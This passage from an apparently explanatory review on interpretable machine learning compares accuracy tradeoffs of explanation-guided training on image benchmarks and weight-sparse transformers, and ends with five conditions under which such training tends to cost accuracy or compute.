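| Waterbirds-100 | 39.6 | 78.1 | 57.2 | 68.5 |
| TravelingBirds | 59.5 | 71.0 | 74.4 | 77.7 |

The large gains are all on datasets whose backgrounds mislead the network at test time. On the two ImageNet collections, the gain is 1.5 points or less, and on Hard-ImageNet accuracy rose while localization fell. In Waterbirds-100, the labels don't determine whether the masks should keep the bird or the background, but the limit on the visible area probably favours the bird because it is more compact.

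Alshami and colleagues call their networks inherently interpretable because the visible regions directly cause the prediction. But a single position in a deep layer summarizes a large part of the image, so a position on the bird can still carry information about the background. The concept models had the same problem when each score could use the whole image.

### Comparisons on text

The result for detectors of AI-written text depended on whether the test text was familiar, but general language models show a more regular tradeoff. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models whose training forces most weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. The researchers measured interpretability by looking for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could still perform a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in the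 sparse models than in ordinary models with similar training loss.

For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. When the researchers enlarged the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both easier to interpret and better at predicting text. A developer can recover some of the lost ability by using a larger model, but this takes more computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that weight-sparse training takes substantially more computing power than ordinary training. Keeping such models interpretable is also still difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have.

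### Conditions that make a cost likely

The theory and the experiments point to five situations in which explanation-guided training is likely to lower accuracy, or at least to be a poor use of resources:

- The shortcut still works at test time, as in Rao and colleagues' tests on everyday photographs.
- The procedure removes too much evidence, as RelDrop did at its heaviest setting on point clouds.
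- The target map is wrong, as the automatic outlines often were in the tests of ALIGN.
- Ample data and strong augmentation have already reduced overfitting, so the constraint has little left to correct, as with SGDrop and ResNet50 on ImageNet.
- The computing budget is fixed. With RelDrop, a budget for 100 ordinary epochs pays for only 40 to 50 guided ones.
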